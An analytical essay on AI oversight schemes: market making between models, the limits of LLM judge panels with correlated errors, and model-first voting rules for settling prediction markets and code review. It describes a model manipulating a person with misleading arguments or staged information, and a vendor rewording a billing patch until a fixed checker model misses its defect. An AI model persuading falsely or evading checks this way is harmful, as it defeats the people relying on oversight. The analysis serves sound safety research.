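*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes using a market to train an AI model, with no money involved. One model predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then updates its prediction, and the process repeats until the prediction stops changing. Developers keep the first model and discard the second. A stable prediction means that the second model can find no further argument that would change the person's mind, but the person may still be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince people more than true ones. If somebody who can't read code finds the case for the billing patch more persuasive than a correct explanation of the log file, the model will learn to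 answer "sound". Hubinger hopes to reduce this risk by letting the second model question earlier versions of itself and expose their lies.

A commenter on the post doubted that the prediction would always settle. Suppose a person has to estimate the sum of 100 numbers but can check only a few. The second model could show her 20 and 30, claim to have picked them at random, and lead her to estimate 2,500 when the true sum is about 1,000. If a misleading argument like this exists against every answer, including the correct one, the process may never reach a stable answer. Hubinger replied that a further argument could expose the trick, and that the second model would then have no reason to use it.

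The second model must also care only about its next argument. Under Hanson's rule, splitting a trade into small steps earns the same total as making it all at once. Hubinger's second model is rewarded for each change of mind, so one that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information a little at a time. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which presents market making among groups of language models as a potentially robust and scalable alternative to debate, likewise proposes agents that can't see past information, to prevent long-term manipulation. But making agents short-sighted doesn't change what the market predicts. If the person at the end would overlook the log file, an accurate prediction of her opinion won't take the file into account either.

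## Language models as judges, and the vote that can overrule them

If a human judge would overlook the log file, the company could ask a language model instead. A model can read the billing patch in seconds at little cost, and it owns no shares in the vendor, although the person running it might. It may still judge the patch badly, so the usual remedy is to ask several models and take the majority's answer.

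### How shared errors shrink a panel

By the jury formula, 31 voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a wrong majority verdict about once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent. But language models often make the same mistakes, because they learn from much the same text by similar methods.

Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if one model's mistake gives no hint about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of n models that are right, when each is right with probability p, as

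p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent models, the last factor is 1. So n correlated models give an average only as steady as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, 31 models count as 31/10, or about three. No panel, however large, counts as more than 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

This effective size measures how much information the votes carry, but it doesn't tell us how often the majority is right. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each judgement as the sum of a factor common to all models and one specific to each. Adding models averages out the specific factors but leaves the common one. Even an infinitely large majority is therefore wrong with probability

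Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the underlying judgements. For models that are right 80% of the time, an r of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37. A single such model errs on 20% of patches, and the largest possible panel still errs on 14%.

### Measurements of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 13% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

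On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The important quantity for the billing patch is ρ, which measures how often they go wrong on the same patch.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average ρ was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of ten people counted as about four to six independent votes on this and two similar tests, though the comparison favours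 people because their own majority defined the right answers.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors overlapped so much (ρ = 0.56) that the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two prompts to make ten judges, had a ρ of 0.18 on the same pairs and counted as almost four independent judges. The majority of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, against 60% for the small models (with ties counted as wrong), so a more independent panel can be much less accurate. On 300 pairs about safety, the leading models' majority was right 68% of the time, less than their individual average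 of 71%.

A judge's errors can also overlap with those of the model it judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. After they controlled for accuracy, every judge still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. If the model that wrote the billing patch treated the open log file as harmless, a similar model may well approve the patch.

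Running the same model several times adds almost no new information. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, one of which was to find faults in short programs. Judgements from different model families had an average correlation (r) of about 0.6, but for repeated runs of the same model the median was 1.00. Majority voting over repeated runs can make results worse when a model is usually wrong about some kind of case. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking mathematical solutions and found that this voting cut one model's score on altered solutions from 76% to 32%.

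Panels sometimes beat their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges of product labels, but together they outperformed each individual combination. Kohli's panel matched its best model on one test and trailed it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two others. Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel, since a buyer without an answer key doesn't know which model is best.

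### What a stake can and cannot change

A bond can encourage an evaluator to choose a model carefully, but majority slashing encourages her to choose the model everyone else uses. Suppose a large panel consists of evaluators who each run a model that is right 80% of the time, with r at 0.6. The majority is then right 86% of the time:

- An evaluator who runs one of these models agrees with the majority 86% of the time.
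- An evaluator who pays for a separate check that is right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agrees with it 83% of the time.
- An evaluator who is never wrong agrees with it 86% of the time.

The better check costs more and leads to more penalties. Raising the stake only makes the difference larger.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often a majority could overrule a correct model. At least one of its 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. On the 14% of questions where at least one model was right but the majority was not, majority slashing would have taken money from at least one model's operator for a correct answer.

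Changing the number of votes needed for approval is more promising. Li and Hai set this threshold according to how common faulty items were and how serious each kind of mistake was. On items they had not used to set it, the threshold reduced average losses by 13% compared with majority voting. Allowing for correlated errors brought the total reduction to 16%.

For the billing patch, missing a data leak is far worse than taking a second look, so the company might require approval from all five models. If each model clears 25% of defective patches, all five would clear only 0.1% if they were independent. With r at 0.6, they would clear about 5%, still far fewer than a single model. The company would also send back many sound patches, about 45% of them if each model wrongly flags 20%.

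### Three models on 1,189 market questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether groups of models settle bets better than single ones. The 1,189 questions came from Kalshi, whose own staff had already settled them. Three models received the same search results for each question and answered separately. (The text names them as GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, while the tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 Nano.)

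| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's arguments | 76.11% |

The majority vote beat the best single model by about six questions, and the weighted vote beat it by about twelve. Kota calls the weighted vote's gain significant, but the reported tests only compare the group methods with one another. A majority vote of three independent models of this quality would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so the three were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent models.

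Some of this correlation came from the shared search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models said no. Evaluators who search separately might avoid some of these mistakes, but probably not all, because the models also misread evidence in the same way.

The recorded answer changes don't support Kota's explanation that the result after debate was poor because confident models talked others out of correct answers. Models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, while the debate method got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple majority. Most of the gap must have arisen before the models saw one another's arguments, so the result is weak evidence about debate itself.

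The three models disagreed on 211 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 89 of them. Majority slashing would have penalised those 89 correct answers. On another 114 questions, all three agreed on a wrong answer, so slashing would have penalised none of them.

Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. The majority was right on 58% of split questions, 88% of unanimous ones, and 98% of unanimous ones where the models were also highly confident. A company could accept the answers in that last group and send the other questions to people. These three models were well behind the best available in 2026, so newer ones would probably get more questions right, but the measurements by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim give no reason to expect the newer models' errors to be more independent.

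### Agreement with UMA's rulings

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, compared models with UMA on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since settled. Five models with web search each answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted. Agreement with UMA's final answer ranged from 71.4% for a search version of GPT-4o to 89.6% for DeepSeek V3.1.

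This measures agreement with UMA, because Wen and colleagues treat UMA's answer as the truth. If UMA was wrong on 5% of the yes-or-no questions, a model that agreed with it on 89.6% of them could have been right on anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6%. By the same standard, a model that correctly said Strategy sold bitcoin in May 2026 would have been marked wrong.

The models may also have found the answers online. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but don't describe any filter to block later reports of the ruling. Kota filtered sources by date, but the cutoff was a day after the market's resolution date.

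Disputed markets are generally harder to judge than other markets, since people rarely post a $750 bond to challenge an obviously correct answer. Only 558 of the 140,582 events that Wen and colleagues collected had been disputed, so a model that got half of those wrong and every other event right would still score 99.8%. A high score over all markets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on disputed ones, and the model's 89.6% on disputed markets probably understates its accuracy overall.

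But not every disputed case is hard. Many disputes only correct a premature proposal, and a single dispute doesn't trigger a token vote. In the typical sequence that Wen and colleagues describe, one dispute is followed by a new proposal that nobody challenges. So token holders probably never voted on some of the "rulings" in the sample.

### A model that reports first

In Gensyn's proposal, a language model answers first and staked voters can overturn its answer. The question is what share of the vote, α, should be required to overturn it.

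Suppose the model is wrong with probability ε. An attacker controls part of the vote, and everybody else votes for the truth. She can get a wrong verdict in two ways:

- If the model is right, she has to overturn its report, which takes a share α of the vote.
- If the model is wrong, she only has to stop the others from correcting it. They need a share α, so she succeeds with anything above 1 − α.

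Gensyn scores the ease of each attack as one minus the share it needs, which gives 1 − α for the first and α for the second. Weighting each by the probability that the attacker gets the opportunity, and taking the larger, gives the vulnerability:

max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

Raising α makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so the maximum is lowest where the two are equal. Setting (1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα and simplifying gives α = 1 − ε, and the vulnerability there is ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95%.

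| Threshold α | Share needed to overturn a right report | Share needed to protect a wrong one | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.475 |
| 65% | 65% | 35% | 0.333 |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.190 |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 0.050 |

The result requires what Gensyn calls credible neutrality, meaning that the first report may depend on the truth and the state of the world, but not on who has bet what. A proposer on UMA can see the bets and may hold some, so the designer must allow for the worst possible ε. The vulnerability then becomes the larger of α and 1 − α, which is lowest at a simple majority, where it is one half. The first reporter must also be accurate, because even a coin toss is neutral.

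### What 5% of the vote can do

The probability of a wrong verdict, which is different from the vulnerability score, depends on how much of the vote the attacker holds, under the same assumptions and with ε at 5%.

| Attacker's share | Wrong verdicts under a simple majority | Wrong verdicts under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% to 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% to 95% | 100% | 5% |
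| Above 95% | 100% | 100% |

The 95% rule is much safer than a simple majority against an attacker who can gather most of the vote, for instance with the p+ε bribe. If holders of just over 5% refuse the bribe, a correct report stands. But a simple majority is safer against an attacker with between 5% and half of the vote, because under the 95% rule that attacker can stop voters from overturning any of the model's mistakes.

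Such attackers are easier to find. In the earlier example, where voters cast 16 million tokens worth $1 each, an attacker needs $15.2 million of tokens to overturn a correct report but just over $0.8 million to protect a wrong one. The UMA.rocks pool, with 8% of recent votes, could block a correction by itself.

Blocking might even be profitable within the system. Suppose 94% of the vote goes to correcting a wrong report and 6% to keeping it. The report stands, and if the system slashes everyone who voted against the final verdict, the slashed stakes of the 94% go to the 6%. Slashing the side with fewer votes would avoid this, but the system would then penalise voters for defending the answer it adopted. Gensyn doesn't specify a slashing rule in its post.

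### Voters who are honest but wrong

The derivation assumes that every voter outside the attacker's control votes for the truth. Liu and colleagues assume instead that a voter may back a false outcome whenever she stands to gain more than she expects to lose in stake. Voters can also make honest mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and errs independently, a large electorate will almost never reach 95% agreement, so the model's mistakes will stand even without an attack.

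In the original vote on the billing patch, 700 of the 1,000 units of stake went to "serious defect". If a model had first reported "no serious defect", and overruling it took 95% of the stake, those 700 units would have been 250 too few, and the vendor wouldn't have had to bribe anybody.

A high threshold also protects a correct report from mistaken voters, so in practice the rule leaves nearly every hard case to the model. This is an improvement if the model is right more often than a majority of voters would be. The rule helps least with the log file that only 40% of readers notice, because if the model misses the file too, the vote can't correct the mistake.

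Gensyn suggests adjusting the threshold to the model's confidence in each answer. If the model's estimated chance of error is 30%, overturning the answer takes a 70% vote, and if it is 1%, overturning takes 99%. This works only if these estimates are accurate. Kota's data suggest that a panel could supply such estimates, with a threshold of about 98% for unanimous, confident answers and 58% for split ones. But 12 of the 563 unanimous, confident answers were wrong, and anyone with just over 2% of the vote could have stopped them from being overturned.

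### Fixed in advance, and therefore predictable

Gensyn would fix the model's weights and prompt before betting starts, to make the first report neutral. Its Delphi platform already fixes the weights. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, whoever creates a market chooses the model beforehand, and nobody can change its weights afterwards. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes two options, a list of approved commercial models or open models that produce a receipt anyone can check by repeating the run, and presents only the second as verifiable. In either case, the market's creator chooses the model and may have a preferred answer.

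Fixing a public model in advance also lets people study its mistakes. Gensyn admits that language models' errors are concentrated and learnable, and recommends auditing a model on questions with known answers. Its formula does allow for an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer. If ε\* is the probability that the model gives an answer she wants when it is false, the best threshold becomes

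(1 − ε)/(1 − ε + ε\*).

Suppose the company asks for one of four grades of defect, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong grades. For an attacker who needs a particular wrong grade, ε\* is 1.7%, the best threshold is about 98%, and the vulnerability falls from 4.8% to 1.6%. This refinement doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

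Both versions treat the model's errors as chance events that an attacker waits for. That is reasonable for a bet on the weather, unless the attacker can tamper with the sensor or plant false reports where the model will read them. But the vendor writes the billing patch, so it can run the fixed model on the patch before submitting it and reword the code until the model answers "no serious defect". If the model has an independent 5% chance of missing the defect in each version, twenty versions give the vendor a 64% chance of finding one that passes. The model is certain to be wrong about that version, and the vendor needs just over 5% of the vote to keep the verdict.

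The company could publish only a hash of its choice of model and reveal the model after the vendor submits the patch. The vendor would then have to practise on other models, which would still be worthwhile because models share errors. If two models each miss 5% of defective patches and their errors are as correlated as those of the leading models tested by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, a defective patch that gets past one has a 58% chance of getting past the other.
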